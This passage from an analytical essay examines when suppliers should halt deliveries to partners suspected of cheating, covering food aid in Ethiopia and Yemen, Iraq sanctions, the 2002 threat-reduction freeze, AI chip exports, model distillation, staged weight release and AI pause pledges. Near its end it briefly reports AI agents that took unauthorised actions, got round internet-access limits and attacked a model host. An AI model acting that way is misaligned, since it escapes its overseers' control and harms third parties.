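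Critics could oppose the halt without defending the existing system, because WFP could have stopped less of its aid. Refugees are the clearest example. By 2024 every refugee camp used ration cards with eye and fingerprint scans, and the evaluators found that refugees whom the system identified almost always received their food. The scans were introduced gradually, so some camps may not have had them in June 2023. Still, WFP had better checks on refugees than on most other recipients, and it stopped feeding them for four months. Most of them were also foreigners with no say in what Ethiopian officials did. WFP might also have run a test distribution in May, two months before the one it held in July.

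A quick change of distributor might not have solved the problem. During the war, WFP itself had assessed needs in Tigray and delivered through non-governmental organisations, and thieves still took food. Tigray's authorities later found 7,000 tonnes of grain missing.

The evaluators doubted that WFP had tried hard enough to keep delivering, and judged that the suspension conflicted with the principle of humanity, which puts relieving suffering first. They accepted that continuing would have been difficult. WFP depended on a few large donors, above all the United States, and was under pressure to stop. The people harmed most had the least say, because they chose neither the officials who ran the distribution nor the donors who paid for the food.

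### Yemen, 2019 and 2023

In June 2019 the World Food Programme (WFP) stopped general food distributions in Sana'a city, Yemen's Houthi-controlled capital. The halt affected 850,000 people. WFP wanted to identify the neediest families independently and to register recipients by fingerprint or other physical features. The Houthis replied that Yemeni law did not allow a UN agency to control the data, according to Devex's *Biometrics disagreement leads to food aid suspension in Yemen*.

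WFP promised to resume food distribution as soon as the authorities agreed to both steps, and it kept running its nutrition programmes for malnourished children and pregnant and nursing women. The two sides signed an agreement on 3 August. WFP (2019) then announced that it would resume distribution after Eid al-Adha, by which time residents had missed about two months of rations.

WFP limited this halt to less than a tenth of the people it was reaching in Yemen, who numbered about 10 million a month in early 2019 according to FEWS NET (2019), a famine early-warning service. FEWS NET credited the wider programme with helping to prevent food security from deteriorating on a large scale. It also reported WFP's complaint that the northern authorities were denying access to some of the people most in need, who were therefore going without food before the halt began.

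The second halt was more than ten times as large. WFP had paused general food distributions in the north by October 2023 and announced this in December. WFP (2023) explained that it no longer had the money to feed 9.5 million people there, and that nearly a year of talks had produced no agreement on cutting the number to 6.5 million. Resuming distributions depended on an agreement about who would stay on the list.

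All 9.5 million lost their rations, including the 6.5 million whom WFP still meant to feed. If the money was enough for 6.5 million full rations, WFP could in principle have given all 9.5 million about two-thirds of a ration. It had cut rations in Ethiopia when funds ran short, and the evaluation there found that the cuts had often driven families to borrow heavily, beg, or take children out of school. Smaller rations would also have left the Houthis in control of the list. But they would probably have done less harm than no rations, at least to the poorest families.

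Twenty-two aid organisations warned in a statement (International Rescue Committee, 2023) that deliveries would take at least four months to restart even after an agreement, because the pause had disrupted the supply chain. WFP made some emergency distributions in northern districts during 2024, but on a much smaller scale than before. Nobody appears to have published a death count comparable to the Tigray census for either Yemeni halt, so the effect of these halts on mortality is unknown.

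WFP may have succeeded in 2019 because its terms were precise and agreement would restore everyone's food. In 2023, agreement would at best have restored food to all but 3 million people, and the Houthis would have had to help take those people off the list. The two sides were also arguing again about who should choose the recipients, so the 2019 agreement had not settled that question.

### Child deaths in Iraq

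During the UN embargo on Iraq, many people came to believe that the sanctions had killed half a million Iraqi children. Later evidence has cast doubt on both main sources for that figure.

In 1995 a team working for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization interviewed mothers in Baghdad and found a very steep rise in child mortality. Sarah Zaidi and Mary Smith Fawzi reported the results in the *Lancet*, and researchers applied the Baghdad rates to all of Iraq and estimated more than half a million child deaths. Zaidi returned in 1996 to check the findings, and the new interviews produced much lower death rates, as she acknowledged in the *Lancet* in 1997.

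The second source was a much larger survey that UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, published in 1999. It gave the following deaths before the age of five per 1,000 births:

| Area | 1984–89 | 1994–99 |
|---|---|---|
| Centre and south, under Saddam Hussein's government | 56 | 131 |
| Kurdish north, outside his control | 80 | 72 |

UNICEF calculated that half a million fewer children would have died in Iraq between 1991 and 1998 if mortality had kept falling as it did in the 1980s. That number depends on both the measured rise in mortality and the assumption that the earlier progress would have continued. Opponents of the sanctions cited the total, while supporters blamed Saddam's government and cited the north, which was under the same embargo, as evidence.

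After the 2003 invasion, researchers could interview mothers without Saddam's officials present. Large household surveys in 2004, 2006 and 2011 asked about past births and deaths, and none found the huge rise in child mortality reported for the 1990s. They put the rate in that decade at roughly 40 per 1,000. The difference between that and the earlier figure of 131 is 9,100 deaths per 100,000 births. *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017) concludes that the government manipulated the 1999 survey. Government employees had carried out the interviews in the centre and south.

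The later figures are far more believable. The later surveys probably missed some deaths, because mothers may forget them or prefer not to mention them. But to turn a true rate of 131 into 40, three surveys would each have had to miss about 70 per cent of the deaths.

They do not show that the sanctions were harmless. Child mortality had been falling before 1990, so even if it only stopped falling, some children died who might have lived. Incomes also collapsed, and many families depended on government rations. Nobody can cleanly separate the effects of the sanctions from those of the Gulf War, which had damaged power and water systems, or from those of the government's choices.

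A counterparty that hides its weapons programmes can also distort evidence about how much a halt is hurting its people. If the supplier believes every claim of suffering, the counterparty has a reason to exaggerate, but if it dismisses them all, people may starve. Independent surveyors therefore need access to check these claims, just as weapons inspectors need access to check compliance. In Tigray, too, the authorities that helped count the deaths wanted food aid to return, although the independent evaluation later supported their broad claim that the halt had done harm.

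### The 2002 threat-reduction freeze

In 2002 the United States stopped launching new projects under its Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, although this work was making the United States itself safer. The programme, which Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar had started in 1991, paid to destroy missiles, submarines and chemical weapons in the former Soviet Union and to guard nuclear warheads there.

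Before the money could go to a country, the president had to certify each year that the country was committed to:

- investing substantially in dismantling its own weapons
- forgoing military modernisation beyond its legitimate defence needs
- not reusing nuclear material from dismantled warheads in new weapons
- helping the United States verify the destruction
- complying with relevant arms control agreements
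- respecting human rights.

Congress set these conditions because, if the United States pays to scrap old Russian missiles, Russia can spend the money it saves on new ones.

In the spring of 2002 the Bush administration told Moscow that it could not certify Russia's commitment to arms control. American officials doubted that Russia had declared all its chemical weapons, and Russia would not open some of its biological facilities. The law required a positive certification, so doubt alone was enough to stop the money, as it was with sanctions relief for Iraq.

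Work under existing contracts went on, but American agencies could not start projects or sign contracts with the new money. Lugar complained that the freeze was delaying security improvements at nuclear weapons storage sites and the dismantling of missile submarines. The halt put little pressure on Russia's leaders, who lost some foreign money and a few contracts. Americans and Russia's neighbours bore the risk that thieves would reach a poorly guarded warhead.

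The law did not let the president waive the conditions, so the administration asked Congress for that power. Congress granted it in August 2002, but only until the end of September, and Bush used it within days. New funding stopped again in October. In December Congress allowed waivers for three years, and Bush signed one in January 2003. A plant at Shchuchye for destroying nerve agents had additional conditions and needed a separate waiver.

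The waivers restored the funding without settling the doubts about Russia's weapons. That was reasonable, because withholding the money did nothing to stop a secret chemical or biological programme and left more weapons in existence. But Russia learned that Washington would probably not maintain a halt that hurt the United States. Congress repealed the certification conditions in 2007.

A waiver in the original law would have avoided most of the delay. The president would still have had to report the doubts to Congress each year, and could then have explained why the work should continue. The food aid halts had the opposite weakness, because the governments and agencies that ordered them did not go hungry and so had less reason to end them quickly.

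### Exemptions, shared costs and compensation

The easiest way to protect civilians is to exempt their supplies from the halt, but those supplies may still not reach them. The 1990 embargo on Iraq exempted medicine and allowed food in humanitarian circumstances. Because the embargo also stopped oil exports, Iraq had little money to buy either. The Security Council offered to allow limited oil sales in 1991, but Iraq rejected the terms. Iraq accepted a later version, the Oil-for-Food Programme, in 1996, and its first food arrived in 1997.

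The UN's Oil-for-Food Programme in Iraq shows how leaders can profit from an exemption to sanctions. An inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, found in 2005 that Saddam Hussein's government had collected about $1.8 billion in illegal surcharges and kickbacks, equal to about 3 per cent of the $64 billion in oil that Iraq sold under the programme. The government made far more by smuggling oil outside the programme.

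Shielding civilians from a halt gives up less pressure when their leaders care less about them. In the earlier example, households lost 60 units of food. Exempting them would remove 6 units of pressure from leaders who gave their losses a weight of a tenth, and 30 from leaders who gave them a weight of a half. The calculation leaves out riots, which may frighten even a dictator, and the money that leaders save when foreigners feed their people.

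Exemptions are less useful when the delivery is food, because exempting everyone in need would leave nothing to halt. The supplier can instead withhold something else, such as budget support, or keep delivering food but take distribution away from the officials it suspects. The second approach requires those officials' consent or another party to protect the distribution. Ethiopia's government eventually accepted this approach, but in Yemen the Houthis controlled the roads and the lists of recipients.

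Suppliers can share the cost of a halt among themselves. Suppose the result of a halt is worth 5 to each of three suppliers, but halting costs the first 10 in lost sales and the others 1 each. The total benefit of 15 exceeds the total cost of 12, but the first supplier will refuse. If the others each pay it 3, every supplier's net cost is 4, so all three gain. Without such an arrangement, the supplier with the most to lose may keep supplying and make the halt useless.

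The United Nations Charter gives third parties only weak protection against the cost of sanctions. Under Article 50, a state can consult the Security Council if enforcing sanctions causes it special economic problems. After the 1990 embargo on Iraq, 21 states, including Jordan, used this right. It did not entitle them to payment, and any help they received depended on donors.

If a halt turns out to be a false alarm, commercial losses such as those from a late shipment are straightforward to compensate, but no payment can make up for a child's year of malnutrition. Where a halt could cause irreparable harm like this, the supplier should protect people while it lasts rather than rely on compensating them afterwards.

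The suspending party can also set aside the money it saves during a halt for the same recipients. That would remove a financial reason to prolong the halt and make it easier for the counterparty to believe that deliveries will resume. VOA reported that after the Ethiopian halt, WFP planned to reach 40 per cent of the 7.2 million people facing acute hunger, and only "if resources are available". Food stocks need similar protection. Stocks in northern Yemen were almost gone when WFP announced its pause in December 2023. A reserve in the country, under WFP's control, could have fed people during the four months it would take to restart the supply chain.

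## Deliveries that cannot be taken back: AI chips, model weights and model access

Food and fuel run out soon after deliveries stop, but an AI chip keeps working for years. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, can never recall them. If the model runs only on the developer's own computers, the developer can cut off access within a minute.

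A delivery's reversibility, meaning how far the supplier can undo it afterwards, limits what a halt can achieve.

| Delivery | What the counterparty keeps after a halt | What the halt prevents | Last useful moment to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel oil | Whatever is in its tanks | Nearly all later use | Before the next shipment |
| AI chips | Every chip it has received, for years | Growth of its stock | Before each chip leaves |
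| Access to a hosted model | The answers it has saved | All further use | While the customer is using it |
| Published weights | A complete working copy | Nothing | Before publication |

Suppose a supplier sends 10,000 chips a month and stops after a year. The buyer still has 120,000 chips, which can do 1.44 million chip-months of work over the next year (a chip-month is one chip running for one month). Continued shipments would have raised that to 2.22 million, so the halt removes only about 35 per cent of the work the buyer could have done. If fuel deliveries stopped instead, a buyer with a month's supply in storage would lose eleven-twelfths of its fuel over the same period.

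This raises the level of suspicion needed to justify a halt. When a mistaken halt did 20 units of harm and continued cheating did 80, the threshold was a 20 per cent chance of cheating. If a halt can prevent only 35 per cent of the harm from cheating, D falls from 80 to 28 and the threshold rises to 42 per cent. A 25 per cent suspicion would therefore justify refusing the first shipment, but not stopping shipments a year later. Instalments also give less protection than they do with fuel, because each batch of chips adds to the last instead of replacing it.

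A halt in chip deliveries has more effect the longer it lasts. Chips fail, and newer ones outperform them. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, also points out that each step up in AI capability multiplies the computing power needed. A buyer left with its old chips can keep running today's models but may be unable to train competitive new ones.

### What a chip licence depends on

A company that wants to sell advanced AI chips to China needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security. Officials decide largely on the basis of what the company declares in its application about the buyer, the destination and the intended use. Sending the chips on to another country, or to a different user in the same country, can require a new licence. Officials may visit the buyer, and they can add a company to the Unverified List if they are unable to check it, but the chips may have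 been moved by then.

Diversion usually means that an apparently acceptable buyer orders the chips and someone else ends up with them. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the US Justice Department accused three people in November 2025 of smuggling chips to China through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia, and in March 2026 it charged three others with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth. Senator Mike Rounds's office cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

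After prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro that March, Senator Elizabeth Warren and others asked the Commerce Department to suspend all licences for Nvidia's AI chips and servers bound for China and Southeast Asia while it reviewed them. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reports the request. Honest buyers would also have lost deliveries. But a review before delivery could still have kept chips from leaving, while an inspection afterwards could only have found some of them missing.

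### Finding a chip

Location verification is meant to reveal diversion without a visit. In the ping-based version, a computer at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies after t milliseconds can be no more than 150t kilometres away. The chip must also prove its identity, for example with a secret key built into the hardware.

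Suppose a chip is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur, and a computer in Singapore gets its reply in 10 milliseconds. The chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of Singapore, so it cannot be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, and this can clear the buyer of moving it there. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the limit is 4,500 kilometres and the chip could be in Hong Kong. But a slow network could also delay the reply of a chip that had never left Kuala Lumpur, so the chip's location remains unverified.

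Even a perfect location check would not show what a chip is computing, or for whom. Chinese AI companies rent computing power abroad, as ChinaTalk notes, so a chip can stay at its declared address and still train a model for a company that could not have bought it. Location is even less informative when the US government has licensed a sale to a Chinese company, because the chip is then supposed to be in China and the open question is whether the Chinese military is using it.

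Employees may know more about how chips are used than any signal can reveal. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026 and sent to the House, would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information. It would also require credible reports to lead to an investigation within 60 days.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require exporters of advanced chips to have some means of detecting diversion. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. The committee's text is looser than the press release carried by Asianet Newsable, which described the bill as a location-verification law. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a passage from the text that accepts "periodic on-site audits" as an alternative to a mechanism in the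 chip. According to ZDNet Korea, the bill does not require companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off, and the commerce secretary could waive parts of it to protect American competitiveness.

Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, objects that the audits need not be random or at very short notice. The bill would also give the commerce secretary up to a year to impose the requirement. If Congress enacted it in December 2026, exporters could keep shipping chips without such a mechanism until December 2027, and many of those chips would still be running in the 2030s.

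In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that chip tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports his account of the conversations, but Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

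The Chip Security Act's best chance of becoming law in 2026 was as part of the annual defence bill. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). In November negotiators were considering whether to add the Chip Security Act and two related bills: the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would tighten chip licensing, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment and press allied suppliers to do the same. Rehman expected the final text in December. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2 December 2026) lists all three among the requests Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, was making of Congress.

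### Selling chips to China

While Congress debated tighter checks, the Trump administration relaxed the limits on sales. In December 2025 it cleared Nvidia's H200 chip for China, and Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) quotes President Trump as saying that 25 per cent would go to the United States. Under a January 2026 rule, officials review licence applications case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*.

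Figures published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 19 November 2026 show that the Commerce Department approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to send. Tencent could buy 150,000, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and BYD 4,000, together 31 per cent of the approved chips. All four are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. The Pentagon added some buyers to that list only after their licences had been approved, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

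Few of these chips appear to have arrived. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries carry the label "Approved, not shipped". In July a Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia has since said it stopped sending H200s to China. The United States could therefore still act on what it had learned about the buyers. If all the chips had shipped in the spring, they would have kept running in Chinese data centres even after a later military listing.

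The case for withholding chips until officials can check their use is that a delayed sale can still go ahead later, whereas a delivered chip cannot be taken back. But most of the verification methods that Scher and Thiergart reviewed are still years away, so the delay could amount to a permanent refusal unless buyers admit inspectors.

Withholding deliveries can also have effects that are hard to reverse. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a congressman regrets the result of his 1998 vote to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers built a supply chain without American parts and advertised their satellites as free of American controls. He fears the same will happen with AI chips, because customers who have built on a competitor's system are hard to win back. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first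 half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

The satellite precedent is a serious warning, but the Huawei figures are weaker evidence. They count chips without comparing their performance. Refused licences also cannot fully explain Huawei's growth, because Washington approved more American chips in those months than Huawei shipped, and hardly any reached China. Buyers may have been put off by the strict licence conditions, or may have had other reasons to buy Chinese chips. The requests for 3.4 million chips suggest that Chinese suppliers were not yet meeting demand. As those suppliers improve, withholding American chips will prevent less harm and lose more business.

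### Cutting off access to a model

A company that lets customers use its model over the internet keeps the weights on its own computers. It can cut off a suspicious customer at once and restore access as quickly if it was wrong. But it may not know who the customer is. In February 2026 Anthropic offered no commercial access to its model, Claude, in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. It had also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the categories impostors had exploited most often.

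A company that cannot tell which customers a restriction covers may cut off all of them. On 12 June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including those in the United States, from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards on some cybersecurity tasks. The company switched both models off for everyone instead of trying to separate users by nationality. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known American use of export controls on a particular advanced model.

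The government then lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July, as Stanciuc reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026). The 19-day halt was easy to reverse, but businesses that had built the models into their products had to find a substitute at once. Anthropic objected that the directive did not specify the security concern, and called for a process "grounded in technical facts", according to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*.

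### What the customer has already copied

Cutting off a customer does not recover the answers it has saved. Developers can train a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. They often do this legitimately with their own models, but rivals can also do it without permission by sending a model very large numbers of queries. Anthropic has published or reported three sets of figures:

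| Disclosure in 2026 | Attributed to | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
| June (22 April to 5 June) | Alibaba | 28.8 million | More than 25,000 |
| September (May to July) | Alibaba | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 |

The February figure comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) and matches its breakdown of more than 13 million exchanges for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. Anthropic told American senators about the June campaign, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026), and Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* gives the dates. The September figure comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026),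 as reported in Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). Since the June and September periods overlap, adding the two Alibaba figures could count some exchanges twice.

All three are Anthropic's own counts, and the companies it accuses are competitors. It says it identified the February culprits with high confidence from technical records, which outsiders cannot inspect. Its accusations have some outside support. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had got round its access restrictions. In September the FBI and two other American agencies said six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, had systematically copied American models, but they may have relied partly on evidence from the same developers.

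The number of exchanges does not measure how much a copier gained. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that distillation shortens China's lag behind the United States by about six and a half months, but ChinaTalk calls the evidence for this estimate scarce.

A developer has very little time to respond. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, according to Exame, a rate that would have exceeded the February total for all three companies in about six days. Volume alone is also an ambiguous sign, because at the peak the accounts averaged about 850 exchanges a day each, which an honest software company could plausibly match. Anthropic therefore looks for highly repetitive requests across many accounts. A developer could also limit the loss before any alarm by giving customers it has not identified a small allowance and raising it after checking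 them.

### The claimed 90 to 99 per cent fall

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic announced new defences against distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claims that "early evidence" suggests a fall of around 90 to 99 per cent in the data that distillers harvest. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes what seems to be the underlying measure, which is that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens (the pieces of text in which Claude works through a problem before it answers). This is equivalent to a fall of 90 to 99 per cent.

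The percentage therefore describes the loss of Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic considers the most valuable data for copying. It does not show that attempts fell by as much, or that rivals' models will improve more slowly. Anthropic also cannot count extraction it fails to detect. OpenAI has reported a similar result from its own tests, in which hired attackers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. But paying customers must still receive the answers and code they ask for, which can also serve as training data. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round the defences.

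Anthropic puts the false positive rate of its detection system below 0.1 per cent. If the system wrongly blocks exactly 0.1 per cent of honest requests, one request in a thousand is an extraction attempt, and the system catches 95 per cent of those attempts, then out of a million requests it would block 950 attempts and 999 honest requests. About half of the blocked requests would be honest. That may be acceptable when the only consequence is one refused request. Banning an account on the same evidence would be much harder to justify, and Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to the campaigns.

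The defences also cost Anthropic money. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the company said it had turned away significant revenue. A company that was only posturing about Chinese competitors would have less reason to accept that loss, although protecting its models from copying also helps its business.

### Publishing weights in stages

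Anyone who has a model's weights and enough computing power can run the model, change it and pass it on. A developer that publishes them can take down its own copy and withdraw the licence, but it cannot delete the copies that other people have made. In the threshold formula, D is then zero, since a halt would prevent none of the harm, and no level of suspicion makes one worthwhile. The developer can suspend only what it has not yet published, so it has to divide the release into stages and decide before each one whether to continue:

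1. Outside testers use the model on the developer's computers.
2. Customers use it there, and the developer watches for misuse.
3. Selected organisations receive the weights under contract.
4. The developer publishes the weights.

The developer can return from the second stage to the first in minutes. At the third stage, it can demand that an organisation delete the weights, but it cannot reliably confirm that nobody kept a copy. After the fourth stage, it can withhold only the next model.

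OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019. It published a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, after reporting no strong evidence of misuse. If it had found misuse in June, it could have withheld the two largest versions but could not have recalled the two already published. Staged release works best when the early versions are too weak to do serious harm but similar enough to the full model to show how people would misuse it.

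Waiting at an early stage can reduce the risk considerably. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and three months of hosted testing would find it 70 per cent of the time. If the testers find nothing, the chance falls to about 3 per cent. They also have to test the model without its safeguards, because people who download the weights can remove those safeguards. Unlike a fuel supplier, the developer cannot make release depend on the recipients' compliance, because it does not know who all the recipients will be, so it has to judge whether the model would be safe in the hands of the least trustworthy of them.

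Other developers can undermine a decision to withhold a model. Two researchers published a replica of the full GPT-2 in August 2019, three months before OpenAI released the original. Anthropic says the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, drew on the cyber capabilities of leading American models to develop GLM-5.3, whose weights are public. The US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence assessed it as the most cyber-capable model with public weights so far, according to The Tribune. If Anthropic is right, Zhipu used access that American companies could have cut off to build a model whose weights nobody can recall. Withholding a model no more capable than GLM-5.3 would also prevent less harm, because attackers could already download GLM-5.3.

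## When the thing at stake is one's own restraint: pausing AI work beside rivals who cannot be checked

A supplier that cannot tell whether the counterparty is complying has a reason to stop delivering. When a party's contribution is its own restraint, the same doubt gives it a reason to resume the work. A developer that has paused training and suspects a rival of secretly continuing may be falling behind without making anyone safer. How long it can wait for proof depends on its response window, which Gan modelled for a pause between two countries.

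Doubt about a rival's compliance can also keep a party from pausing at all. It was one of the American government's reasons for refusing to join a Soviet halt in nuclear testing.

### The Soviet test moratorium, 1985–87

On 29 July 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The moratorium would last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States also stopped. The United States kept testing, but Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times. In December 1986 his government warned that it would resume testing after the first American test of 1987. That test came on 3 February, and the Soviet Union resumed on 26 February. It had gone almost 19 months without testing, during which the United States carried out more than twenty tests.

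The Soviet Union resumed testing in response to American tests that anyone with a seismometer could detect. The Reagan administration, by contrast, argued that it could not verify a halt, that the Soviet Union had tested heavily just before stopping, and that the United States needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and develop new ones.

It also had in mind the nuclear testing moratorium that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had begun in 1958 without a treaty. In September 1961 the Soviet Union began a large series of tests. It must have prepared them while the moratorium still held, which shows that a party can comply with a moratorium and still use it to get ready. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks but needed until the following April to start a major series in the atmosphere.

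The technical dispute was about small explosions. A bomb set off in a large underground cavity shakes the ground much less than one packed tightly in rock. In a 1966 American experiment in a Mississippi salt dome, the cavity weakened the signal about seventyfold. At that rate, a 5,000-ton explosion would look like one of about 70 tons, which distant instruments could miss or mistake for a mining blast.

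Private scientists tried to reduce the doubt. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, the environmental group where Cochran worked, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near each country's main test site. By July American seismologists were recording in Kazakhstan, within a few hundred kilometres of the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk. The Soviet Union had shown that it would allow foreign instruments into a region it had long closed to outsiders. But the stations came too late to record the moratorium's first 11 months, and they were far from the other Soviet test site, in the Arctic. When Soviet testing resumed, the hosts had the Americans switch off the equipment during the explosions.

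The Reagan administration still refused to stop testing. It held that the United States would have to test for as long as its security depended on nuclear weapons, so better instruments alone would not have changed its answer. American doubts about Soviet compliance were reasonable in 1985, but records that Russia published in the 1990s list no Soviet tests during the moratorium. In October 1991, with the Cold War over, Gorbachev announced another moratorium, and the United States began its own a year later, before any treaty provided for verifying a complete halt.

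### Promises that depend on rivals

Several of AI developers' promises depend on what their rivals do. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets the safeguards it must have before releasing a dangerous model. The revision allowed OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

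Only a release triggers this clause. Outsiders can see a release, and they can often test the released model's safeguards. Suspicion alone would not trigger the clause, nor would a rival's secret training run.

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026. Under the old policy, it would have stopped training a model that reached a given level of capability unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Semafor reported that an executive saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". He was objecting to competitors' visible progress, so better verification would not have resolved his objection.

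In June Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the company loosely modeled the idea on agreements on intermediate-range missiles. Anthropic said that all the leading developers would have to take part and have a credible way to show that they had slowed. A pledge on those terms doesn't commit a company to anything until someone builds a way to check compliance.

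The next month 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, and the frontier is the most capable AI at a given time. The signatories urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. Some of Anthropic's senior leaders signed it, according to a company post quoted by Fortune (2026).

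Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) turned the idea into a plan that September. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up AI development, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm with the same faults but greater abilities could take over the entire internet.

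His plan has three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

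Only the first step is unconditional, and it requires a commitment to be checked but not to slow down. The second step has to wait, partly because of competition law. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought companies could start work on safety without waiting for an antitrust exemption or new legislation, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He said OpenAI already wrote a safety case, an explicit argument that the work is safe, before training runs likely to make a model much more capable.

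### What set off the pauses of 2026

While they argued about coordination, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their own work.

| Company and date | What it held back | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Part of the training of its latest models, for two weeks | Stronger safeguards after its agents attacked Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, summer | Some training, and new product features | Unauthorised actions by its own models during tests |
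| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Safety and security work, after an agent in training got round limits on internet access |
| OpenAI, September | Release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra | The model's unauthorised behaviour |
| Anthropic, November | The start of training for its next model, by at least six weeks | Better security and alignment, with no particular incident |
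| Anthropic, November | General release of new advanced models | Safety and security measures had to keep up with development |

In five of these six pauses, the company cited its own models or safeguards. In the other, the November training delay, it said it wanted to meet a higher standard. Rivals influenced what the companies were willing to promise, but their unverifiable conduct did not set off any of the pauses, and no company cited them as a reason for stopping.

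Anthropic's summer pause partly involved reassigning staff. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work. That gave the pause a condition for ending, although Anthropic itself judged whether the teams had met it. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents at Google and Meta similar to Anthropic's.

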